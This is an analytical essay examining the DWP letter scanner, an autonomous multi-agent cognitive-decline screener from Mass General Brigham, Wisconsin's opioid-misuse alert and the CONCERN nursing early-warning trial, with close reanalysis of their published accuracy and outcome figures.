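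### Telling people that software scans their letters

*AI use for welfare system in doubt* (Toth, January 2025) reported that DWP did not tell claimants about the scanner. The department wrote in its internal data protection assessment that people whose letters it scans "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative". Meagan Levin of Turn2us, a charity for people in financial difficulty, objected to DWP processing claimants' medical and financial details without their knowledge and consent.

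The government statement in Toth's article defended several AI prototypes that DWP had dropped and did not mention the scanner. In its later transparency record, DWP says that staff assess each case themselves and that the scanner has no effect on benefit awards. This is a good answer to anyone who fears that software will cut their payments, but Levin objected to the secrecy of the scanning, which human review of the flags doesn't reduce.

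DWP's *Personal information charter* promises that when the department processes people's information, it will "make sure you know why we need it". DWP could argue that anyone who writes to a benefits office expects it to read the letter, and that software only speeds this up. That argument is reasonable for a letter about rent, but less convincing when someone mentions a suicide attempt to explain a missed appointment and is put on a list without knowing it.

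Telling people that software scans their letters could also help in practice, because the person who wrote a letter is often the first to know that a request for help has gone unanswered. DWP could print a line on its own letters saying that software checks incoming post for urgent needs but can miss them, and giving a number to ring in an emergency. Some readers might rely on the software too much, so the warning that it can miss urgent needs would have to be prominent.

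Researchers struggled to learn about the scanner too. Anna Dent's *DWP AI* describes freedom-of-information replies stating that DWP had introduced it in 2023 and that the model was "pre-trained", but not what it was trained on. Dent had to guess the supplier and named a company other than Accenture. She also asked whether DWP was confident that it found everyone who was vulnerable.

The government had made transparency records mandatory in February 2024, but DWP published its first a year later, for a different tool. In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2025), the Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom-of-information law, ordered DWP to release the names of the other tools it planned to register. He held that the public has a right to scrutinise such tools, especially when they are already in use. DWP published the scanner's record two months later. It includes an answer to Dent's question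 about the model, but not to the one about missed people.

### What an unflagged person can contest

DWP marks the record's appeals section as not applicable because the scanner doesn't change anyone's benefit. This may not matter much to people the scanner flags wrongly, since they can turn down help they don't need. Someone whose letter it missed has a more serious complaint and less evidence to support it. PublicTechnology's *DWP amends personal data guidance to reflect use of ‘automated processing’* (2023) quotes DWP's promise to tell people more if it makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. The woman at her sister's house would not be told, because DWP does not treat a missing flag as a decision.

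The scanner only draws up a shortlist, and staff decide what to do about the people on it. The only reason nobody looks at the other letters early is their low score. DWP's security policy for AI tools requires users to check the accuracy of AI output, but the analytics team can't do this for letters that never appear on its list.

The woman could still complain that DWP ignored her letter and wrote to the old address. If the department's answer didn't satisfy her, she could go to the Independent Case Examiner (2025), who reviews whether DWP followed its rules and standards. She could win without knowing about the scanner, because DWP had her letter and failed to act on it. But the remedy would probably concern the office that was slow to read the letter. Unless the investigator asked how the scanner had scored it, the scanner would go on missing similar letters.

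It might be hard to reconstruct how the software classified a particular letter. DWP says it deletes the data it used to classify a document and passes on only the output. It gives no version number for the model. An investigator could run the original scan through the software again, but the result would be reliable only if DWP had kept the thresholds and label wording from the day the letter arrived. DWP could store these settings with each document's number and scores, without keeping another copy of the letter.

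## Screening doctors' notes for cognitive decline without a human reviewer

DWP's developers tuned the letter scanner by hand, changing its thresholds and label wording until it passed their tests. Jiazi Tian and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, have given that kind of work to software. Their system reads doctors' notes to find patients whose memory or thinking may be getting worse. The hospital group's *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline* presents it as one of the first fully autonomous systems of its kind. The study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in January 2026, used more than 3,300 notes from 200 patients.

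New Alzheimer's drugs work best when started early, and many patients are diagnosed too late to benefit fully. Formal memory tests take staff time that clinics often lack. Notes from ordinary visits may contain hints of decline, such as a daughter's worry about her father's forgetfulness, but few doctors have time to search for them.

### Five agents and a set of labels

The system runs on Llama 3.1 8B, a small LLM that a hospital can install on its own computers, so no patient data has to leave them. Each of its five "agents" is an LLM with its own standing instructions. *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026), by CLAI, the research group behind the study, describes their jobs. The specialist reads a patient's notes and decides whether they show a cognitive concern. One "improver" examines the specialist's false positives and another examines its false negatives. Two "summarisers" turn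 the improvers' comments into new instructions for the specialist.

The team also released Pythia, an open-source tool that runs this loop. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The specialist classifies every case in a development set, and the program compares the answers with clinicians' labels to calculate recall and specificity. If both reach the user's targets, the loop stops. Otherwise it works on whichever measure falls short, starting with recall if both do. An improver explains each error that lowered that measure, and a summariser rewrites the instructions. If F1 then drops, Pythia restores the previous instructions and gives the summariser the failed ones as an example to avoid. At the end, it keeps the instructions with the highest F1 on the development set.

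In an invented example, the specialist misses a man whom a clinician had labelled positive and whose note says "daughter now sorts his pills". An improver explains that relatives taking over daily tasks can be a sign of decline, and a summariser adds this to the instructions. In the next round, the specialist flags a woman whose daughter sorts her pills because the woman has broken her wrist. The other improver and summariser then add an exception for physical injuries.

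The process is "autonomous" in two ways. Nobody edits the instructions while the loop runs, and, according to TechTarget's *How a multi-agent AI system can help identify cognitive decline*, no clinician has to order the screening or fill in a form. But the system still depends on people, who set the targets and designed the agents' instructions. Clinicians had also already reviewed the records and noted which patients had cognitive concerns, and without those labels the program couldn't identify wrong answers.

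Hossein Estiri, who directs CLAI, compares the agents to clinicians in a case conference. The comparison fits the tuning better than the screening. A new patient has no label, so the improvers have no known errors to explain. In Pythia's design, only the specialist reads that patient's notes, using the final instructions, without a second opinion from the other four agents.

The researchers intend a flag to lead to a formal assessment, and Estiri told TechTarget that humans have to make the decisions. But those decisions begin only after a flag. If the specialist answers "no", nobody is asked to look at the patient.

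### Results on new patients

Tian and colleagues tuned the system on a set in which half of the cases were positive and tested it on an independent set in which about a third were. They compared it with a workflow in which experts refined the instructions. HealthDay's *AI model can screen for cognitive impairment from clinical notes* (2026) gives the main results. The study's term for recall is sensitivity, and F1 combines recall with precision.

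| | Balanced set | Independent set |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, autonomous system | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| F1, autonomous system | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| F1, expert-written instructions | 0.87 | 0.81 |

The autonomous system also had a specificity of 98% on the independent set. The experts' instructions did better than the system on new patients, which is the comparison a hospital would care about. CLAI's claim that the system "optimized itself better than we could optimize it manually" is true only of the balanced set.

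The published figures are enough to estimate the counts. The system missed 16 positive cases, which Fierce Healthcare's *Study* places in the independent set. A recall of 0.62 means there were 42 positive cases, of which the system found 26. An F1-score of 0.74 then implies two false positives, because 2 × 26 ÷ (2 × 26 + 16 + 2) = 0.74. If a third of the cases were positive, there were about 127 cases, and the system correctly left about 83 of them unflagged.

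Both estimates are imprecise because the counts are small. The 95% range is about 47% to 75% for recall and about 92% to 99.7% for specificity, which depends on just two false flags.

### Why recall fell

CLAI attributes the fall in recall to "prevalence shift", meaning that concerns were less common in the second set. Prevalence alone can't lower recall, because recall is measured only on patients who truly have concerns. If software finds 91 of 100 such patients, its recall stays at 91% when 100 healthy people are added to the test. The specialist also processes each case separately, so its answer for one patient doesn't depend on how many others have concerns.

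The change in prevalence, which affects F1 through precision, should account for only a small part of the fall in F1-score from 0.93 to 0.74. A recall of 0.91 and an F1-score of 0.93 on the balanced set imply a specificity of about 95%. If recall and specificity had stayed the same, going from one half positive to one third would have lowered F1 only to about 0.91. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because a system with a true recall of 91% would almost never find as few as 26 of 42 positives.

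A different mix of patients could explain part of the fall in recall. Mass General Brigham reports that the system did well on full clinical narratives but poorly when a concern appeared only in a problem list, the part of the record that lists a patient's diagnoses. If the independent set had more such patients, recall would drop regardless of prevalence.

Overfitting is another likely cause. The loop revised its instructions to suit the balanced set, so some of the revisions may have fitted only those patients. The comparison with the experts supports this explanation. Both workflows faced the same change of patients, but the experts' F1 fell by 0.06 and the autonomous system's by 0.19. The comparison is imperfect, because the experts refined their instructions across three LLMs and the sets were small.

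The researchers told TechTarget that they had expected lower recall because the system is conservative. But a conservative system would miss more patients in both sets, so this could explain low recall better than it explains a drop in recall between the sets.

In their follow-up study, Cagan and colleagues saw Pythia overfit more severely. They used a larger model and 400 notes, half for tuning and half for testing, and looked for three symptoms. The rarest, brain fog after Covid, appeared in 3% of notes, or about six in each half. Recall on the test notes swung between 100% and zero from round to round. In two rounds, the system found no cases of brain fog but was still at least 95% accurate.

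The researchers then added a "guiding agent" that redirected the system when its scores stopped improving. For brain fog, F1 reached 0.47 on the tuning notes but was zero on the test notes. Running all seven rounds and keeping the version that scored best on the tuning notes worked better. That version had an F1 of 0.25 on the test notes, compared with 0.06 for an expert word list that flagged every note. But for all three symptoms, this method kept the first-round version, so the six later rounds of self-improvement did not improve the final scores.

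CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) concludes that active monitoring and intervention can make things worse. This may be true of the guiding agent, but that agent was also software, and it reacted to scores on the tuning notes. The experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if a clinician read some of the notes and corrected the instructions.

The remedy depends on the cause of the fall. CLAI proposes adjusting the threshold and recalibrating for prevalence. Pythia's specialist answers only yes or no, so it would have to produce a score before either change was possible. A lower threshold might then find more patients, but it wouldn't correct instructions that fit the first set too closely. Correcting them would take more labelled patients for tuning, and then a fresh set for testing.

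### Precision when concerns are less common

Prevalence does change how far a doctor can trust a flag. This table applies the published recall of 62% and specificity of 98% to 1,000 patients:

| | One third positive | 5% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 333 | 50 |
| Flagged rightly | 207 | 31 |
| Flagged wrongly | 13 | 19 |
| Missed | 127 | 19 |
| Precision | 94% | 62% |

CLAI says clinicians can trust the system's flags. That seems fair where a third of patients have a concern, as in the study. But the researchers want to screen routine notes on a large scale, and concerns are likely to be less common among patients who come in for other reasons. If only 5% of patients had a concern, almost four in ten flags would be false.

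The 62% is also very uncertain because it rests on those two false flags. At 5% prevalence, precision would be under 30% if the true specificity were 92%, and over 90% if it were 99.7%. Data from several hundred more patients without cognitive concerns would narrow this range considerably, and a hospital would need that data before it could plan how many assessments to offer.

Even a precision of 62% might be acceptable for a tool that only recommends an assessment, but the misses are harder to accept. Moura, a neurologist and co-author, described the system to TechTarget as "a big cast-net screening tool". Such a tool should find most people with concerns, even if it also flags many without them. This one flags few people wrongly but misses nearly four in ten of those with concerns. Llama 3.1 8B is now an old, small model, and a newer one might well do better, but a hospital would have to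 test that on its own notes.

### Re-reading the disagreements

Tian and colleagues also checked whether the human labels were right. Where the system and the label disagreed, clinical experts reread the records. Live Science's *Can AI detect cognitive decline better than a doctor?* reports that the experts did not know which answer had come from the clinicians and which from the software.

Two different results of this exercise have appeared. Mass General Brigham says the expert sided with the system in 58% of disagreements, while HealthDay gives 7 of 16 false negatives, or 44%. The main difference is in the cases they count. False negatives are only the patients whom clinicians labelled positive and the system passed over, whereas disagreements also include false positives. (Live Science applies the 44% to disagreements in general, which doesn't match HealthDay's account or CLAI's.)

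The two false positives in the independent set can't fully explain the gap, though, because even if the expert sided with the system on both, the total would be 9 out of 18, or 50%. Given that the expert sided with the system on 7 of the 16 false negatives, the smallest total that rounds to 58% is 14 out of 24. So at least six of the disagreements probably came from elsewhere, most likely the balanced set, where the system also made a few errors. If so, some of the labels used for tuning were doubtful too, and the improvers were explaining mistakes that the specialist may not have made.

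Mass General Brigham takes the 58% to mean that the system often made sound judgements that human review had missed. This is a slightly odd description of the seven false negatives, where the clinicians had recorded a concern and the system had not, because only a false positive can reveal a patient whom the clinicians overlooked.

The expert's support also doesn't prove that those seven patients were well. Fierce Healthcare reports that the human reviewers had complete medical records, while the system had only the notes. A reviewer's label could therefore be right about the patient even if nothing in the notes supported it. Estiri told Live Science that in many disputed cases the system did not flag a patient because the notes didn't describe memory problems or confusion, even if the record listed a diagnosis of cognitive decline elsewhere. That is reasonable if the system is meant to report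 what the notes describe, but much less so if it is meant to identify patients whom someone should assess.

Mass General Brigham counts concerns that appear only in a problem list among the system's genuine errors. Some fairly similar cases seem to have been counted as genuine errors and others not, so the reviewers may not have agreed on what counts as a cognitive concern. In the independent set, a second reading overturned seven of the 42 positive labels, or one in six. Labels this uncertain can still be used to detect a large drop in performance, but they are a weak basis for choosing between two systems whose scores differ by a few points.

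Re-reading only the disagreements also favours the system, because it can turn apparent errors into successes but never the reverse. If the seven rulings are right, recall rises from 62% to 26 ÷ 35 = 74%. But suppose the expert had also read the cases on which the system and the label agreed, and had found no real concern in the notes of four of the 26 patients marked positive by both, and a real concern in the notes of five of the 83 marked negative by both. Recall would then be 22 ÷ (22 + 9 + 5) = 61%, slightly lower than before the re-reading, and precision would fall from 93% to 79%.

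These extra errors are hypothetical, but the researchers could look for real ones by giving the expert a random sample of the agreed cases mixed with the disputed ones, without saying which are which. Having a second expert read the same cases independently would show how often two specialists agree.

### Plans for a pilot

When the study came out, no clinic was using the system, and Estiri said it was "not a finished product". In April, New England Council's *Mass General Brigham researchers harness AI to detect early signs of Alzheimer’s* (2026) reported that the hospital group was looking for charitable funding to start a pilot within three to four months (by July or August). No pilot results or evidence of better patient outcomes appear to have come out since.

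Other hospitals could try the system sooner because Pythia is free and runs on ordinary computers. Estiri told Fierce Healthcare that it is much cheaper because it doesn't need a human, but he also said each health system must adapt it to its own patients. For that, a hospital would need clinicians to label a set of its own records. This may well take more work than writing the instructions, which is the work the system saves.

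Julia Adler-Milstein, a health informatics researcher who was not involved in the study, told Live Science that flags help if they are accurate, reach the right person and lead to a clear next step. A pilot could measure these three things among flagged patients, but to find missed cases it would also need to offer formal assessments to a random sample of unflagged patients. In the 5% example, 19 of the 950 unflagged patients have a concern, so a sample of 200 would include about four of them. Rereading their notes would not be enough, because some of them may not have told their doctor anything that suggested a problem.

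## Hospital alerts drawn from clinicians' notes

Unlike the autonomous cognitive screen, two other American systems have sent warnings to hospital staff long enough for researchers to track patients' outcomes. At the University of Wisconsin's hospital, staff receive an alert when a patient may be misusing opioids. At four hospitals in and around New York and Boston, staff see a coloured icon when a patient may be about to deteriorate. In both cases, staff decide what to do next.

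### An alert about opioid misuse

A Wisconsin hospital has addiction specialists who can start medication for inpatients and refer them for treatment after discharge. Before 2023, these specialists saw a patient with an opioid problem only if a doctor thought to ask them. *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* (Afshar, Adelaine and colleagues, 2023) describes how the hospital automated the search for these patients.

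Every 15 minutes, a program collects new notes of all kinds and converts them into codes from a standard medical vocabulary, in which "heroin misuse" and "history of heroin misuse" have different codes. A neural network trained on tens of thousands of patients' answers to a drug-use questionnaire then uses the codes to estimate the probability of opioid misuse. The alert threshold is a probability of only 0.05.

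The conversion program can detect negation, but the team left that function off. A note that a patient denies using heroin may therefore produce the same drug code as a note that he uses it, and the network has to use the other codes to tell the two patients apart. It seems to have performed fairly well, with 87% recall and 76% precision in an earlier validation.

The team's later results paper includes a real emergency note about a man with abdominal pain. His past diagnoses include "heroin overdose", listed between a broken finger and a childhood knee complaint, and the model gave him a probability of 0.68. A doctor about to prescribe painkillers would want to know about the overdose. But the published note omits its date, and he may not need an addiction specialist if he has been in recovery for ten years.

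The alert appears when a doctor or other provider opens a flagged patient's chart. It recommends a consultation with the addiction team and preselects an order for a withdrawal assessment. The provider can accept or dismiss it, but it returns each time someone opens the chart until a provider acts on it.

### Thirty-four consultations

*Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2024) compared hospital stays from March to October 2023, when the alert was running, with stays in the same months of 2021 and 2022. Addiction specialists saw patients in 1.51% of stays with the alert and 1.35% without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.09 (95% interval 0.93 to 1.28), where 1 would mean no change. The paper was a preprint, and a version later appeared in *Nature Medicine*.

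At the old rate, the specialists would have seen about 237 patients during the alert period. They saw 267, about 30 more, and providers ordered 34 of those consultations through the alert. Because these two numbers are close, the alert may well have brought in patients whom nobody would otherwise have referred. However, the interval for the increase includes zero.

The researchers planned a non-inferiority test, which checks that a new arrangement isn't worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The automated workflow passed, but their conclusion that it could match the doctor-led one is too strong. They had set the margin at half a percentage point when they expected about 3% of inpatients to have an opioid problem. The actual consultation rate was 1.35%, so more than a third of consultations could have disappeared without exceeding the margin. Doctors could also still refer patients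 themselves, so the study compared doctors with an alert to doctors without one. Excluding all 34 consultations that came through the alert, the rate is still 1.32%, which would also have passed the test.

Those 34 consultations came from 4,328 alerts raised during 157 hospital stays, or 127 alerts for each consultation. The hospital averaged only about 18 alerts a day, but they were concentrated on a few patients, with a median of ten per stay, so the same teams saw the same message repeatedly. Ancker and colleagues linked this kind of repetition to desensitisation.

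Staff dismissed nearly 3,800 alerts and gave no reason for about nine in ten of them. The researchers say that most of the reasons were unrelated to the model's accuracy, but the most common of the 355 or so recorded reasons was that the alert was inappropriate (102 cases). The unexplained dismissals could have many causes. A surgeon might dismiss an alert because the patient has no opioid problem, or because she opened the chart only to check a potassium result.

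When staff first dismiss an alert, the hospital could learn more by asking them whether the patient misuses opioids. The answers "no", "yes, already being treated" and "don't know yet" would separate the model's mistakes from its badly timed alerts. A firm "no" could also stop the alert from returning, which would give staff a good reason to answer.

When planning the service, the team expected about 26 alerts per 1,000 hospitalised patients, but the system raised alerts in only about nine of every 1,000 stays. Some of the gap may be because the team excluded certain patients from the alert after staff interviews. But if 3% of patients misused opioids, there were about 530 such stays, and the system flagged fewer than a third of them even if every flag was correct. The study doesn't report recall for live use, and measuring it would again require a random sample of patients without an alert.

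### Readmissions after a consultation

The most widely reported result is a fall in 30-day readmissions among patients who saw an addiction specialist, from 13.7% before the alert was introduced to 7.9% afterwards. Afshar and colleagues give an adjusted odds ratio of 0.53 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.91). When emergency visits were also counted, the ratio was 0.67 (0.47 to 0.94).

The alert is unlikely to have caused most of this reduction. At the old rate, 36.6 of the 267 patients would have returned, and 21 did, a reduction of 15.6. But only 34 of the 267 had a consultation that came through the alert, and at the old rate fewer than five of them would have returned. Even if none of them did, at least two thirds of the reduction occurred among patients whose doctors had ordered the consultation in the ordinary way.

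The researchers suggest that the repeated alerts reminded doctors of the addiction service. That is possible, since a doctor could dismiss the alert and order a consultation later. They could test this by counting how many of the other 233 patients had triggered an alert before their consultation.

Better treatment during the stay doesn't obviously explain the fall either. The share of consulted patients who received medication for addiction dropped from about 57% to 47%, and the median time from admission to consultation rose from 8.4 to 11.7 hours. A change in which patients saw the specialists is at least as plausible an explanation. After the alert began, fewer of the consulted patients had liver disease or misused alcohol, and patients without these problems may be less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for an overall illness score, but a single score can't account for every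 such difference.

Readmissions among all adult inpatients didn't change (odds ratio 1.00, interval 0.94 to 1.07). This is weak evidence against the alert, because even 16 fewer readmissions would barely affect a total in the thousands. The lack of change does suggest that the fall among consulted patients wasn't part of a general trend at the hospital.

The University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health makes a stronger claim than the preprint. Its *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment* reports that patients whom the AI identified had 47% lower odds of readmission than patients whom providers referred. In the preprint, the 47% comes from comparing all consulted patients in 2023 with all consulted patients in the earlier years, and providers had referred most of the 2023 group themselves.

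The university also reports nearly $109,000 in savings. In the preprint, the hospital spent $6,801 for each readmission avoided, and 16 times that amount is $108,816. If that is where the figure comes from, it is a cost rather than a saving. The $6,801 also excludes the $355,700 spent on building the system. Including it would raise the cost to almost $30,000 per avoided readmission over the first eight months, compared with about $16,300 for an average readmission. The start-up cost would matter less with each further year of use, but only if the alert caused the reduction in readmissions.

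Other hospitals may struggle to afford even the running costs. The review *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management* finds that the evidence for AI-assisted screening is stronger for opioid misuse than for alcohol or cannabis, but that only well-resourced institutions have so far used such screening successfully.

### Nurses' record-keeping as a sign of worry

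Experienced nurses often notice that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs change. They may check the patient more often or add a comment to a reading, but doctors rarely look at these entries. CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses), is meant to bring these nurses' worries to everyone's attention.

Much of the model's information comes from when and how often nurses write, although its name suggests software that reads what they write. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) lists the inputs to version 2.0. Fifteen concern nurses' activity, such as taking a blood pressure, commenting on an oxygen reading, withholding a scheduled drug or writing a note at all. The model counts each of these separately for usual and unusual times of day,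 making 30 inputs. It ignores the readings themselves, so a pulse of 60 and a pulse of 160 both count as one measurement. Another four inputs concern time, such as the day of the week.

The remaining 21 inputs to version 2.0 come from the content of notes. NLP software looks for mentions of signs such as chest pain, an abnormal mental state or "general concern". The number of inputs doesn't show how much each one affects the score.

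The hospitals tested a different version, 1.5. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021), includes note content among the model's inputs. But the summary of version 1.5 in the supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti and colleagues, 2025) describes only extra checks, their timing and nurses' decisions about treatment. One example is a nurse who takes vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy requires them every six. Another is a nurse who withholds a heart drug because the patient's pulse has dropped to about 60 from its usual 90.

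The trial tested the score as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of note content from the effect of timing. It is good evidence that nurses' behaviour contains useful information about patients, but much weaker evidence that software can interpret nursing notes.

Using nurses' charting behaviour avoids some of the language problems that affect other systems. For example, a misspelled "denies" does not change a count of blood pressure readings. But a nurse with too many patients may record little about someone she is very worried about, so a low score could reflect a busy shift rather than a stable patient.

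The score could also create a feedback loop. A nurse who sees a raised score may check the patient more often, and those extra checks can raise the score further. The researchers anticipated that recording habits might change and planned to update the model every three months, but after an interim analysis at the first site they decided that no update was necessary.

### A trial in 74 hospital units

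CONCERN updates its score every hour and displays it as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list that staff see when they log in. Nurses, doctors and other prescribers can double-click the icon to see which factors raised the score and how the score has changed over three days. The icon doesn't interrupt anyone, and the hospitals kept their existing rules for responding to a deteriorating patient. To limit alert fatigue, the protocol set the colour thresholds so that 2–3% of patients would have a red icon and 20–25% a yellow one.

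In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) used a computer to assign 37 units to show the icon and 37 to continue without it. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays, excluding palliative patients and those with do-not-resuscitate orders. A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event occurs in two groups, so a ratio below 1 favours CONCERN.

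| First event in the stay | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.84 (0.66–1.08) |
| Unplanned move to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |

Patients in the CONCERN group also had shorter stays, 6.6 days compared with 7.2 in the other group. The adjusted ratio was 0.914 (0.902 to 0.926), a reduction of 8.6%, although the preprint's text gives 11.2%. Readmissions within 30 days were about the same in both groups (odds ratio 0.99, interval 0.93 to 1.05).

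The 36% lower risk of death, remarkable for an icon that nobody has to click on, depends on how the researchers counted deaths. They counted only the first event in each stay, so a patient who developed sepsis on Monday and died on Thursday is counted under sepsis rather than as a death. The totals confirm this, because the four events and the discharges without any of them add up exactly to the number of stays in each group.

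The adjusted ratios imply roughly 100 fewer deaths in the CONCERN group than expected under usual care, but also roughly 100 more unplanned transfers to intensive care. Some of the transferred patients will have died there, and the table excludes those deaths. If a quarter of the extra transfers ended in death, the real reduction would be nearer 75 than 100, which would still be an important benefit. The table also excludes deaths after sepsis or cardiac arrest in both groups, so the 36% reduction doesn't cover all hospital deaths. A count of all deaths in each group would resolve this.

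The sepsis result is less certain. Before adjustment, the hazard ratio was 0.82, so differences between the patients account for more than half of the apparent benefit. The trial's definition of sepsis also depends partly on whether staff order cultures and give antibiotics, so an icon that changes what staff do could change the number of recorded cases without changing the number of infections.

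Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* says the trial found that CONCERN detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods. That figure comes from the 2021 study of old records, in which a red score 48 hours before an event was about as informative as a high score on two vital-sign scales six hours before one. The 42-hour difference doesn't mean that staff in the trial had that much more warning about each patient.

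### What randomisation adds

A before-and-after study can't separate the effect of a new tool from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. Between 2021 and 2023, Wisconsin's inpatients became somewhat less ill and their average stay shortened. The illegal drug supply may also have changed, or local clinics may have offered more appointments to people leaving hospital. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

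At each site in the CONCERN trial, units with and without the icon were studied over the same year and faced the same waves of Covid and staff shortages, so these pressures are unlikely to explain a difference between the two groups. A computer assigned the units, so keen managers couldn't volunteer their own wards for the new system.

But the trial randomised 74 units rather than 60,893 individual patients, which made chance imbalances more likely. By chance, the usual-care group had 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group had nine. The usual-care patients were also slightly more ill on average. Either difference could have made CONCERN look better than it was. Adjusting for both only changed the result for deaths from 0.636 to 0.644, so these particular imbalances probably weren't important.

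Patients also moved between units with and without the icon, which would usually make the groups more alike and hide some of the benefit. Staff knew whether they could see the icon, and this could have biased the results in either direction. The training and posters that came with the icon may have made staff more alert to deterioration in general, and the trial can't separate that from the effect of the score.

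Wisconsin could have run a similar trial by showing its alert on a random half of the wards. Both halves would have had the same specialists, patients from the same area and the same drug supply. With only 157 flagged stays in eight months, the trial would have needed much longer, or several hospitals, to detect a difference in readmissions. But it could have shown fairly soon whether flagged patients were more likely to see a specialist when their doctors received the alert.

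### Silent runs

In a silent run, the system scores live records but hides its flags from anyone who would act on them, so a hospital can check the software before it affects patients. Accuracy becomes harder to measure once staff respond to alerts, because a correct warning can look like a false alarm. If a red icon prompts treatment that prevents a cardiac arrest, the records will show the icon but no arrest.

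In Wisconsin's smaller "silent testing", Afshar and colleagues had a doctor review the records of 100 patient encounters from 2021, chosen to include extra patients with substance-use codes. Recall was 93% (95% interval 66% to 99%) and specificity was 92% (84% to 96%). The intervals suggest that the model found 13 of 14 patients with opioid misuse and wrongly flagged seven of the other 86.

The researchers considered this similar to the earlier validation, in which specificity was 99%, but in practice the two are very different. If 3% of patients misuse opioids, a specificity of 99% means about ten false flags per 1,000 patients and a precision of roughly 75%, while 92% means about 78 false flags and a precision of around 26%. The small test may have underestimated specificity, since patients with alcohol problems are harder to classify than patients with broken hips. Silently scoring every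 admission for a few weeks would have given the hospital a better estimate. The hospital could also have counted how often staff opened flagged patients' charts, and so predicted the ten alerts per stay.

Silent scores can also provide a fairer comparison group. In their 2023 protocol, the researchers planned to run the model over two years of old records and identify the patients it would have flagged. They could then have compared how many flagged patients saw a specialist before and after the alert began. Instead, they measured consultations among all adult inpatients. Fewer than one stay in 100 was flagged, so even a large improvement for those patients would barely change the overall rate. If the consultation rate among flagged patients had risen from 25% to 40%, there would have been about 24 more consultations, and the hospital-wide rate would have risen by only 0.13 percentage points.

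CONCERN's protocol also included silent scoring, both on the control units and in a final phase with the icon turned off. Scores from the control units would let researchers compare red patients whose staff saw the icon with red patients whose staff didn't. If the icon saves lives, deaths should fall mostly among yellow and red patients. A similar fall among green patients would suggest that something else, such as the training, was responsible.

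### Pop-ups, icons and pagers

Both systems depend on someone looking at a screen. Wisconsin's alert appears only when a provider opens the chart, and Afshar and colleagues say that staff overlooked some alerts for this reason. A CONCERN icon can turn red just after a doctor has looked at the list. A delay in seeing the alert may be harmless for an addiction consultation, which can usually wait until the afternoon, but it is much more serious for a patient who may stop breathing.

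A hospital could instead have the software page a rapid response team, staff who go to deteriorating patients, as soon as a score crosses a threshold. Nobody would need to notice the flag, and the team would examine the patient in person rather than judge the alert from a screen. Hospitals can do this without using notes. Epic's Deterioration Index, for example, uses mainly structured data such as vital signs.

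Automatic paging requires far better precision than an icon does. CONCERN's protocol lists 721 beds in the study units at Columbia's main hospital. If all of them were full and 2–3% of patients were red, 14 to 22 patients would be red at any time. An icon can mark all of them with little extra work for staff. A response team couldn't keep visiting all of them, so the hospital would have to page only when a patient first turned red, or set a much higher threshold. A higher threshold would miss more patients, and ward staff might assume that a patient was safe because no team had arrived.

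Paging also changes the nurse's part in the decision. An icon lets the bedside nurse combine the score with what she has seen and decide whether to call for help, whereas a page summons the team before she has given her judgement. Paging could help a junior nurse who hesitates to call a doctor at night, but it could also pull the team away from a patient whom another nurse was right to worry about.

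### Alert burden and extra work

CONCERN's designers avoided interruptions because of nurses' experience with earlier systems. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom*, a 2020 article for nurse leaders, describes sepsis alerts that go off for patients who are clearly not at risk. Each alert disrupts the nurse's work, and nurses eventually tire of them. Software in which nurses rate their own worry adds to their paperwork. CONCERN instead uses entries that nurses already make.

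The developers also tested prototypes with 17 nurses and six doctors in simulated cases, and clinicians in focus groups said they wanted to see the reasons behind a score. This work probably made the display more useful, but it doesn't show how nurses felt after a year of seeing yellow icons on a fifth or more of their patients. A nurse with five patients would usually have at least one yellow icon on her list, and she could easily stop noticing it.

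Wisconsin's evidence from staff is thinner. Before the launch, the team interviewed three nurse practitioners and two doctors, then added an option to refuse the consultation. After a pilot, it surveyed providers who had used the alert. All six who replied found it helpful and said it didn't disrupt their work. Six people are too few to represent a whole hospital, and staff who found the alert annoying may not have replied. The thousands of later dismissals are more informative about everyday use, even though staff gave no reason for most of them.

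The hospital's AI committee planned to review the alert every quarter for alert fatigue, continued effectiveness and fairness between groups of patients. Such a committee could usefully look at repeated alerts separately. If most of the 34 consultations came from the first or second alert, the hospital could stop sending the message after that and lose very few consultations, but the repetition would be easier to defend if some came from the ninth or tenth.

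Much of the extra work from CONCERN falls on intensive care. The adjusted ratio implies about three more unplanned transfers per 1,000 stays, or nearly two a week in a hospital with 30,000 stays a year. Early transfers may partly explain why fewer patients died on the wards, so a hospital shouldn't treat them simply as false alarms. But each one requires a bed and specialist nurses, and if intensive care is already full, staff may only learn from a red icon that a patient needs a bed they can't provide. Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for the medical newsletter JournalFeed, was enthusiastic about it but advised hospitals to increase their intensive care capacity before introducing a similar system.

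## An AI check on clinicians' notes in Nairobi clinics

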